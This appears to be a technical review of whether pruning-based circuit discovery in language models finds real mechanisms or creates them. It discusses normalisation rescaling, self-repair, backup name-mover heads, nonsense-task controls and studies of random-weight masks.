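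Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what the final normalisation does to the answer when one attention head is ablated and nothing else comes after it. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisor before and after, and let $\Delta d$ be the change in the head's own contribution to the correct token's logit. Then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

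Suppose the logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the head shrinks the vector by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. With a ratio of about 1.05, removing the head would not change the logit. The first term, 0.2, is large because it scales with the whole logit, most of which comes from other components.

They then measured the divisor for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well, but the result still suggests that replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero doesn't avoid the problem. Across many heads and layers, rescaling made up for an average of very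 roughly 30% of a removed head's contribution, though they treat this figure as showing the direction of the effect more than its size. They removed one head at a time, whereas a circuit search removes nearly everything at once.

### What happens when researchers hold the scale fixed

Drori suspected that his circuits got low losses with so few units by "cheating". The full model might contain many units that each contribute a little towards the right answer. A circuit could keep only a few of them, and the final normalisation would magnify their small contribution. The vector entering the final normalisation was indeed smaller in the pruned model.

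He tested the idea by running the full model on each batch of prompts, saving every divisor, and using them in the pruned model. With the divisors frozen, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. So the ordinary circuits are small at least partly because of an amplification that doesn't exist in the full model.

If rescaling is the main reason circuits are unfaithful, freezing the divisors should also make circuits behave more like the full model on new prompts. Drori tested this on the indirect-object task, using prompts in which both names have the same gender, a kind not used in the search. Circuits found with frozen divisors did better on these prompts in the larger of two models but, to his surprise, worse in the smaller one. He notes that he tuned the search settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so the difference between the models may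 be due to luck in those settings. He still thinks freezing is "morally correct", though it doesn't fully solve the problem.

Amplification can also come from the scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the final logits, which has much the same effect as a smaller divisor in the last normalisation layer. Freezing the normalisation layers in their method would therefore remove only one of the two sources of amplification.

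Zhang ran into the same problem in image classifiers and found that exact freezing can fail outright. Mean ablation sometimes makes a token's vector much larger than it was in the full model, and dividing this by the smaller original scale produces numbers too big for the computer to handle. Nine circuits collapsed to zero units during training as a result. Zhang therefore uses a clamp, in which every normalisation divides by

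$$\max(s_{\text{clean}},\, s)$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the full model's scale on the same image and $s$ is the scale in the pruned run. If the full model's scale is 10 and pruning shrinks the vector to size 1, the layer still divides by 10. If pruning inflates the vector to size 50, the layer divides by 50. The clamp rules out amplification but allows the opposite.

Zhang searched for circuits with the clamp on, then ran the same circuits with and without it. The table gives each circuit's fidelity as Cohen's κ, which measures how often its decisions match the full model's, corrected for chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

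| Model | Fidelity with clamp | Fidelity without clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% of weights removed, retrained to copy the dense model | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 70% removed, retrained on labels | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 90% removed, retrained to copy the dense model | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 90% removed, retrained on labels | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Zhang also tested the reverse, training other circuits on the correct labels with normalisation free to rescale, then freezing normalisation at the full model's scale. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model, 19.2 in a model with 70% of its weights removed, and 11.3 in one with 90% removed. Each circuit works best under the scaling it was found with, and changing only the divisor alters many of its decisions. This is strong evidence that rescaling affects what circuits do. The scores are for whole circuits, so they don't show that any single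 unit's role changed.

The size of the effect differs between models, so it can distort comparisons. On 20 image classes with the clamp, the 70%-sparse model's circuits were larger than the dense model's by 0.77 percentage points of all units, and the 90%-sparse model's were larger by 0.29 points. When Zhang evaluated the same rankings of units without the clamp, the sparse models' circuits were smaller than the dense model's, by 0.18 and 2.32 points respectively. Only the 0.77-point difference is clearly different from zero, but the sign of the comparison evidently depends on whether the clamp is used, which many readers would regard as a technicality. The comparison between sparse and dense language models would be worth repeating with the scale held fixed.

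The commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition argues that adversarial removal also makes freezing unnecessary. This seems plausible because the adversary can leave most of the units outside the circuit running. The vector would then keep roughly its usual size, and a circuit that relied on a tiny divisor would fail.

### Which mechanism caused the recorded cases

The algebra is proved, and each of the three mechanisms can change what a unit responds to. We can only conjecture which of them changed Drori's units, because he reports the units' values but not the inputs that produced them. He also didn't look at the same three units with frozen divisors. The recorded values narrow the possibilities a little.

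The change in unit 1651 looks like a shifted threshold. In the full model, the unit is near zero on both female names and ordinary words, and in the pruned model only the female names go negative. Rescaling its responses to all words by the same factor would have kept the two equal. Another possible explanation is AbsTopK, which sets all but the largest values by magnitude at a given place in the network to zero. Gao and colleagues generally keep a quarter of the values, and Drori does the same throughout the residual stream. A unit can therefore read zero because others were larger, and its value can appear once pruning removes them. That might explain why the response to female names appeared, but not why the response to male names disappeared.

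For unit 244, a common change of scale is also an unlikely cause. In the full model, the unit's value at the final token doesn't depend on the first name, and multiplying it by a constant wouldn't change that. Losing a cancellation would make the value depend on the first name. So would a change in attention, which the formula for $z(x)$ leaves out because it holds the attention weights fixed. If the circuit lacks some of the head's queries or keys, a different share of the first name reaches the final token, as in Drori's head with uniform attention.

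Unit 1455 could have changed in any of these ways, since it comes after the nonlinear step of an MLP. The change may also have come from earlier units that feed into it. In the question circuit that Drori describes, an attention output in the same layer already picks out questions. This output reads a value unit that is positive on words such as "why" and "do" and negative on pronouns. It gives more weight to earlier words, so "do you" makes it positive and "you do" makes it negative. All of these activations come from the pruned model. If the attention output also picks out questions in the full model, the change arose somewhere between it and unit 1455; otherwise, the change began earlier.

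Two measurements would mostly explain why a unit responds differently after pruning. The first is to average each removed input's contribution $w_i a_i(x)$ in the full model separately over each group of texts that the unit seems to tell apart. The second is to rerun the pruned model with the full model's divisors, and once more with the full model's attention weights.

| Mechanism | Removed contributions in the full model | What undoes the role change |
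|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | Equal on the groups that the unit tells apart | Adding back the missing constant |
| Lost cancellation | Opposite to a contribution that the circuit kept | Restoring the removed path |
| Rescaling | No particular pattern | The full model's divisors |
| Changed attention | No particular pattern | The full model's attention weights |

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the frozen-divisor test on a different kind of role change. In GPT-2 small, removing the heads that copy the right name makes certain backup heads matter more. When the researchers repeated the removal using the intact model's divisors, the backup heads kept about 80% of that increase, so rescaling can't explain most of it. Freezing the divisors also reduced the increase in other heads, which made the backup heads easier to identify.

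The share of a change attributed to rescaling can depend on the order in which one makes the changes, because the scale multiplies everything else. In the rescaling example, the next layer's reading rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Changing the divisor from 10 to 1 first raises the reading by 1.8, and shrinking the component then lowers it by 1.5. If the component shrinks first, the reading falls by 0.15, and changing the divisor then adds 0.45. Both orders end at 0.5, but rescaling's share differs so much between them that a single percentage for "the part due to normalisation" would mean little without the order.

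One could also look for role changes in a network without such normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that, with fine-tuning, a linear map can replace LayerNorm in every GPT-2 model without a substantial loss in performance. A role change after pruning one of these models could not come from rescaling. This test would not show what happened to Drori's units, though, and the fine-tuned models differ systematically from the originals.

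## Tests of whether pruning finds a circuit or makes one

The mask search selects for any deletion that lowers the task loss, even if it helps only through its side effects. As a result, a kept unit can do something in the pruned model that it never did in the full model.

A commenter on Drori's post, who works on parameter decomposition, says that by ablating important nodes whose effects cancel, you can get "basically any end result you want with very few nodes".

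In an invented example of how this could work, each of 20 units raises or lowers the logit of "is" relative to "when" by 1, with no pattern to the effects.

| Units | Effect after a male name | Effect after a female name |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (5 units) | +1 each | +1 each |
| Group B (5 units) | +1 each | −1 each |
| Group C (5 units) | −1 each | +1 each |
| Group D (5 units) | −1 each | −1 each |
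| All 20 together | 0 | 0 |
| Group B alone | +5 | −5 |

With all 20 units running, the model is equally likely to predict "is" or "when". With only the five units in group B, it predicts "is" after every male name and "when" after every female name. Those five have the same values and weights as before, but the search has removed the fifteen units that offset them, so a coincidence now looks like a gender circuit.

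Real tasks have more than two kinds of input, but real networks also have far more than 20 units. Suppose the prompts use ten names, as Drori's pronoun task does. If a unit's effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently for each name, it has the right sign on all ten with probability $2^{-10}$, or about one in 1,000. A network with 10,000 such units would contain about ten that have the right sign on every name by chance. The search doesn't need even these, since only the total effect has to be right. Finding a set of units that works is easier still in a trained network. Names of the same gender appear in similar sentences, so a unit that responds to "leo" is more likely than chance to respond to "peter".

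This also weakens the evidence from a circuit's small size. There are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 units from 10,000, but only 1,024 ways to assign two answers to ten names. Most of those sets of units do nothing useful, but the search only has to find one that does.

### A task the model never learned

One way to test whether pruning makes a circuit in practice is to run it on a task for which the model should have no circuit. Drori altered the pronoun task so that the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. For example, the circuit has to continue "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and "when rita went to the woods," with "when". He computed the loss over the whole vocabulary, so the circuit also has to give the correct word a higher probability than "he", "she" and every other word.

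The search found a circuit of about 30 units with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% on the target word. The ordinary pronoun task needs around 10 units for a similar loss.

The nonsense circuit probably reuses units that respond to gender. The model presumably has such units because it needs the gender of a name to choose between "he" and "she". The search had to supply the path from gender to two unrelated words, and the weights limit how it can do this. Some of the units that respond to names must also affect the logits of "is" and "when", directly or through later units, and the search can keep the ones that change those logits in the right direction. The result is therefore better evidence that pruning can create output roles than that it can create input roles.

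The real task needed 10 units and the nonsense task needed 30, which is evidence for the method. If pruning could make any circuit equally easily, both tasks would need the same number of units, so the real circuit evidently uses something the model learned in training. Drori finds this "somewhat reassuring" but still thinks 30 is worryingly few. The comparison also used a single pair of words and zero ablation. Repeating it with fifty random pairs would show how many units nonsense circuits usually need. If the real circuit were smaller than nearly all of them, it would be hard to attribute to the search alone, though some of its units could still have their roles because of pruning.

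A more common control is to compare the circuit with random sets of the same size. *MechRL* (2026), which likens circuits that merely exploit the search objective to "reward hacking", includes this among its three checks. But a random set will usually fail whether the search found the circuit or made it, because the search selects for performance in both cases. The nonsense task is a better control because the search has the same freedom but the full model has no mechanism for it to find.

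### Masks on untrained networks

Drori's suspicion goes back to research on image recognition. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network when trained on their own. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* and found that a mask can give a network much of its accuracy without any training of the weights.

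They began with an untrained network that classified handwritten digits with chance accuracy, about 10%. They trained a copy, noted which weights ended up large, and kept only those weights in the untrained network, at their random starting values. Accuracy rose to nearly 40%. Keeping only weights that ended up large without changing sign raised it to about 80%. Finally, they froze the random weights and used gradient descent to train the mask, which determines which weights are kept. The table compares these masks with ordinary training on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

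| Network | Trained mask on random weights | The same, with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, photographs | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, photographs | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, photographs | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Rescaling here means multiplying a layer's weights by the ratio of its total number of weights to the number the mask keeps. This compensates for the missing weights, much as a normalisation layer amplifies the few units left in a pruned transformer. In the deepest network, rescaling raises accuracy by 11 percentage points.

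In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave each random weight a score, kept the highest-scoring 30% of weights in each layer, and used gradient descent to adjust only the scores. Their masked Wide ResNet-50 kept 20.6 million random weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights.

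They explain this by counting. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to be as good as a trained network, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them is good enough is roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and there are ten billion subnetworks, this is about 0.00005. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, which they aren't, but the experiments fit the idea. Accuracy was best when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, where the number of possible masks is largest. It also rose when the researchers widened the network but had the mask keep the same number of weights, which also increases the number of possible masks.

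No unit in these networks was trained to help recognise digits or photographs, so any role it has in the masked network comes from the mask. Someone could describe that role accurately and learn nothing about the network before masking.

Still, these masks keep a large share of the weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues got poor results as the share approached zero. Drori's circuits keep about ten units out of thousands. But telling five male names from five female ones is far easier than ImageNet. Drori does not report the natural control, which would be to prune an untrained copy of one of his models on the same tasks.

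A reader of Drori's post asked whether the random-weight results were just the lottery ticket hypothesis. The reader argued that anyone who searches enough random scraps of metal will find a usable screw, but that this doesn't prove a screw's shape tells us nothing about its purpose. Drori replied that lottery tickets are trained and the subnetworks he cited are not, and the reader conceded the point. The analogy is still a fair warning, because finding useful subnetworks by chance in a random network doesn't show that those in a trained network are also there by chance. The case against pruning therefore has to rest mainly on trained networks.

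### Circuits that follow a different rule

In the prompts Drori used for pruning on the indirect-object task, the two names always had opposite genders, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". Two rules fit all of these prompts. One matches the gender of the first name, and the other takes the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, peter urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

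The full model, whose residual stream is 3,072 entries wide, gets 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts right. A model that used only the second name would get nearly all the same-gender prompts wrong, so the full model must rely mostly on the first.

Drori ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, many of these gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, which he shows as a large spike in a histogram without giving a count. A circuit that had only lost the relevant information would give the correct pronoun a probability of about 50%, but these circuits strongly favor the wrong pronoun, as the second-name rule predicts.

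The full model's two scores hint at where that rule came from. Suppose the first name adds $a$ to the log-odds of the right answer, while the second adds $b$ when the genders differ and subtracts $b$ when they match. Then

$$a + b = \ln\frac{0.89}{0.11} \approx 2.1, \qquad a - b = \ln\frac{0.81}{0.19} \approx 1.5,$$

which gives $a \approx 1.8$ and $b \approx 0.3$. This is rough, because it treats averages over many prompts as if they came from one, and the same-gender prompts may be harder for some other reason. But if it is about right, the search didn't invent the second-name rule. It kept a weak influence and deleted the stronger one that normally outweighs it. A unit in such a circuit could respond to the second name in both models and yet decide the answer only in the pruned one.

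Adding same-gender prompts would rule out the second-name rule, so one could blame the prompts instead of the search. Such prompts are easy to add here, but a researcher has to notice the ambiguity first, which gets harder as tasks become more complicated. Picking the best-scoring circuit from many runs doesn't reliably help either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes 30 runs of each search method per task. Among circuits of equal size, the one with the better faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on held-out prompts.

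Simplified models can also fail on new inputs even when they weren't chosen for low task loss. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the second attention layer, for instance by compressing its queries and keys to a few dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

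Another simplification, which made each token attend only to its best match, erred in the opposite direction. On nesting deeper than any in the training set, it did slightly better than the original model, which got about 75% right, so someone studying the simplified version would have overestimated the original. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between simplified and original versions of larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

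Failure on new inputs is not by itself a sign that the search made a circuit. Drori's result gives more reason to suspect that it did, because the circuits follow a definite rule that the full model mostly doesn't, and the rule varies with the random seed.

### Many circuits for one task

If each task had one circuit and pruning found it, repeated searches should return the same units. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

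The researchers then looked for every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average. The same values can fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's value is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.3 count as "on", and AND if only values above 0.7 do. Only the way later neurons use these values could favour one gate over the other.

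None of the other networks that Méloux and colleagues trained had exactly one reading either. The median number of readings rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for language models, which learn many tasks, but they are also vastly larger, and larger networks had more readings in these experiments.

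Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They found one circuit for the Mary-and-John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each gets every test prompt right with everything else set to zero. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 2%.

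Both circuits also pass a necessity test, since removing either one reduces the model's accuracy to about 46%. This is surprising because removing the first leaves more than 90% of the second in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are vital, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is inactive. The search objective includes a term that favours circuits whose removal ruins performance on the task, so passing this test is not independent evidence.

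Over 20 searches without the overlap penalty, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 of them (0.30%) appeared in every circuit. With the penalty, 11 of 7,382 did (0.15%). Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no common core, but this measure is very strict, since a connection that each search has an 80% chance of keeping has only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. Random sets this sparse would have no connections in common, so the few shared ones are probably important. Indeed, 11 connections alone achieve over 90% accuracy, and three achieve 86.7%.

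Those three connections run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a "negative name mover" because, in the full model, it attends mainly to the correct name and *lowers* its logit. Yet here it produces correct answers by itself, and the wiring may explain why. The circuit has no connections to the head's queries or keys, so the head should attend equally to all tokens, like the one in Drori's pronoun circuit. It would then lower each name's logit according to how often the name occurs. John occurs twice and Mary once, so John's logit would fall more and the model would answer "Mary".

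If this conjecture is right, pruning has reversed the head's effect on the answer in an ordinary dense model. But the conjecture doesn't fully explain what happens when the three connections are removed from the full model. Removing any one leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cuts it to about 31%. The full model therefore seems to depend on them in a way we wouldn't expect if their role were purely negative.

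The number of circuits that qualify depends on what the search requires of them. Chen and colleagues ran Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning method with two objectives. When the objective was the task loss, the two least similar circuits for the Mary-and-John task shared 6.4% of their connections. When the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the two least similar circuits shared 34%. Gao and colleagues use the looser requirement, the task loss, and so does Drori.

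Other searches give more stable results. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs with different seeds and different prompts produced circuits that shared 80% to 100% of their connections. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a search with a consistent bias would also produce similar circuits each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

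If a unit belongs to one valid circuit but not another, the full model may or may not use it. Suppose two groups of units each add 3 to the correct logit, and a lead of 2 is enough. Either group can do the task alone, so a valid circuit can omit one of them even though the full model uses both. But the search may also have produced the circuit containing the unit by removing whatever normally cancels the unit's effect. Chen and colleagues write that their alternative circuits are all active during normal operation, but running each circuit alone can't establish this. Distinguishing the two cases requires examining the unit in the full model.

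### Checks against the full model

In one check that starts from the full model, Drori ablated each unit on its own, ranked the units by how much the task loss rose, and counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly. He considers this weak evidence because many of the missing units were active almost everywhere, in no pattern he could interpret. He suspects they act roughly like constant biases, keeping later layers' inputs in their usual range. A circuit could omit these units and still correctly describe how the model tells Leo from Rita.

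Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit is still the best evidence that pruning can find a real mechanism. The circuit uses the average output of its open-bracket detector as a measure of nesting depth. If this average exceeds a threshold applied by a later head, the model closes the list with two brackets.

In a simplified example with 10 tokens of text, a flat list has one open bracket and an average of 0.1, while a nested list has two and an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But this threshold should misclassify a flat list that follows a stray open bracket, because the extra bracket raises the average to nearly 0.2. It should also misclassify a nested list of 20 tokens, which averages only 0.1.

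Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model makes both mistakes. It failed on long lists, and an unmatched open bracket in a code comment before a flat list made it close the list with two brackets.

The long-list prediction gives stronger evidence of averaging than the stray-bracket prediction does. A stray bracket would cause errors in any mechanism that counts brackets without checking whether they belong to the list, but a long list would not cause errors in a mechanism that added up the brackets instead of averaging them. The falling value of the depth channel in the unpruned model also directly supports the channel's name, regardless of how the search found it.

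However, Gao and colleagues produced the final circuit partly by hand, removing redundant units and rescaling others to compensate. Its success therefore doesn't show that circuits taken straight from the search would also succeed. Drori ran a comparable test on his own circuits, using same-gender prompts, and many of the circuits failed.

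## What other components do when one is removed

In most of the cases so far, the deletions were selected by a search, which may favour deletions that change roles. Researchers have also removed a few attention heads by hand from ordinary dense language models. Some of the remaining heads then behaved differently, although nobody chose the removals for that effect.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

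The best-studied case is the Mary-and-John task. Wang and colleagues score the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", a difference that averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. In their circuit, early heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and middle-layer heads use this to steer later heads' attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

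To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, the researchers replaced the outputs of the three they had found with averages. The lead fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers called eight of them "backup name movers".

Before the removal, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers but had little effect on the answer. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first "John", and one attended to the second "John". Wang and colleagues did not study these differences in depth.

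Gong and colleagues measured how much the backup heads change when the name movers are removed. In the intact model, the eight backup heads together add 0.57 to the correct name's lead, about 0.07 each on average. Without the name movers, they add 1.68, or 0.21 each, and the total lead falls only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact run, the lead fell by a further 0.57. This brought the total loss to 0.85, three times the loss from removing the name movers alone.

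The backup heads respond more to the removal of the name movers than to similar damage elsewhere. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after a removal. When they removed the name movers, a backup head ranked above a non-backup head 94% of the time. When they removed the matched sets, this figure was about 40%, which is no better than chance.

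The name movers seem to inhibit the backup heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed the weights that connect the two groups and found that backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. Removing the name movers therefore changes where the backup heads attend on the same prompt, so their input role changes as well as their effect. The signal they react to is less clear, because erasing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit made little difference to most backup heads.

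Wang and colleagues also found that removing the three name movers reversed the effect of head 7 in layer 10, so that it favoured the correct name. This head is the negative name mover in the three-connection circuit from *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, and the result makes it more plausible that pruning nearly everything reversed its effect there too.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer, both before and after each replacement.

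When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some later attention layers raised the answer's logit more, and some later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues give no separate figure for rescaling.

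Self-repair doesn't require dropout, the practice of randomly switching off units during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2 learned backups because of dropout, but DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without it and the model still showed self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, mostly on a million tokens each, and defined

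$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's own direct effect on the correct token. If a head supplies 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the logit rose after the removal. Rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's contribution, and part of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to the logit and such a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The neurons involved changed with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the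 tokens examined.

A recent study separates these contributions exactly, though only on the Mary-and-John task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, write the loss in the correct name's lead as

$$\text{loss} = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is what the removed heads contributed, $R$ is the gain when heads that suppress the answer suppress it less, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.51 from $B$, 0.32 from $R$, and the remaining 0.14 or so from rescaling by the final normalisation. Most of the repair therefore came from components that changed their output.

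The amount of compensation varies with model size. When a contribution of 0.5 was removed, the other components restored about 0.55 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, more than was lost, but only about 0.12 in the 12-billion-parameter model. Results from GPT-2 small may therefore overstate how much a large model compensates.

Even when repair is weak, the other heads can still change what they do. Gupta and colleagues also held the responding heads at their normal outputs to see how much worse the loss would be. The table shows three of their six model sizes. A negative loss means the lead grew.

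| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and suppressing heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the largest model, the backup heads prevented 0.30 of loss, but the total contribution of all the remaining heads outside the suppressing group rose by only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in opposite directions may partly cancel, but they haven't tested this. Covering 90% of the positive response took 34 heads at 12 billion parameters and one at 1 billion. So a large model could have more role changes, each of them smaller, and a measurement of the total effect could miss most of them.

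### Switches and counterweights

Is a backup head idle until the name movers fail? Gong and colleagues describe an extreme case in which it is. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, and let $b$ be the backup's activity. The support for the answer is

$$q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

With $b = 1$, the support is 1 either way, but while $q = 1$, changing $b$ has no effect. They prove that no score based on the unit's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone in the intact model can distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant unit.

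Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that real components wait like this. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carry just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they turned their signal down in steps. On their scale, $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 is neutral, and −1 is the signal that belongs to the opposite statement. For most of the other units they tested, the contribution to the correct verdict roughly followed a straight line:

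$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A straight line with negative $\gamma$ means that the unit counteracts the core signal with a fixed strength throughout, and that removing the signal only ends that opposition. The response of a unit that acted as a switch would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 units, 52 had reliably negative slopes and 16 had reliably positive ones. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at values in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fit the pattern, all with negative slopes.

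This is good evidence against a simple switch, but it has limits. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights favour or disfavour words about truth, and the lines hold only within the model's normal range of signals. Gong and colleagues' own data also count against a switch, since the backup heads already contribute 0.57 in the intact model and their contribution grows gradually as more name movers are removed. A completely idle backup seems to be a limiting case.

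How a unit should be described depends on which account is right. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron's contribution to the correct verdict rose from −0.10 to +0.25 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal. "Supports the correct verdict" would describe this neuron only after a strong intervention, while "opposes the core neuron's signal" would describe it throughout and so could still apply after pruning. However, someone who studied only a circuit without the core neuron could not discover the second description.

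### Backup paths as OR gates

Some researchers describe backups in terms of logic gates. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, sort the connections into a component by what happens when they are cut. With two equal inputs, the ideal cases are:

| Gate | Effect left after cutting one input | Effect left after cutting both |
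|---|---|---|
| AND | None | None |
| OR | All | None |
| ADDER | Half | None |

Most circuit searches start from the intact model and remove parts. Such a search can find all the inputs of an AND gate, since removing any of them does damage. With an OR gate, removing either input has no effect until the other is gone, so a search that favors small circuits may keep only one. Starting from a corrupted run and restoring parts has the opposite weakness, because restoring one input is enough to activate an OR gate but not an AND gate. The paper therefore combines the two procedures.

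In GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task, cutting one connection of a supposed OR gate changed the output little, and cutting two changed it more. The second result is more informative because the method partly guarantees the first. It labels a connection OR when the removal-based search misses it but the restoration-based search finds it. The paper also reports that OR gates typically link several backup paths for the same function.

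The mask searches in Gao et al. and Drori also remove components and penalise circuit size, so they may keep only the side of an OR gate that the full model uses less.

Wang and colleagues had already used an OR gate to explain why a circuit can perform well and still be incomplete. They proposed that a circuit and the full model should also respond alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit failed the hardest version of this test, even though it included backup heads. When some sets of heads were removed, the circuit's lead differed from the full model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's normal lead.

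An OR gate is also too simple a model of the backup heads. Cutting one input of an ordinary OR gate doesn't change the other. But the backup heads change their output when the name movers are removed, because the name movers influence where the backup heads attend. Finding an OR gate therefore shows that an alternative path exists, but not what that path does while the main one is working.

### What this means for reading a circuit

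Suppose a search on GPT-2 small kept the backup heads and dropped the name movers. The resulting circuit could have a low task loss, since the full model keeps 89% to 95% of its lead without the name movers. A researcher looking at the circuit's activations would see heads that attend to "Mary" and copy her name, and would reasonably conclude that these heads produce the answer. But in the intact model, the eight backup heads directly supply only 0.57 of a lead of 2.57, and most of the copying happens elsewhere. No one has reported this exact circuit, and pruning the rest of the network could change the heads further, but the manual removals show that the mistake is possible.

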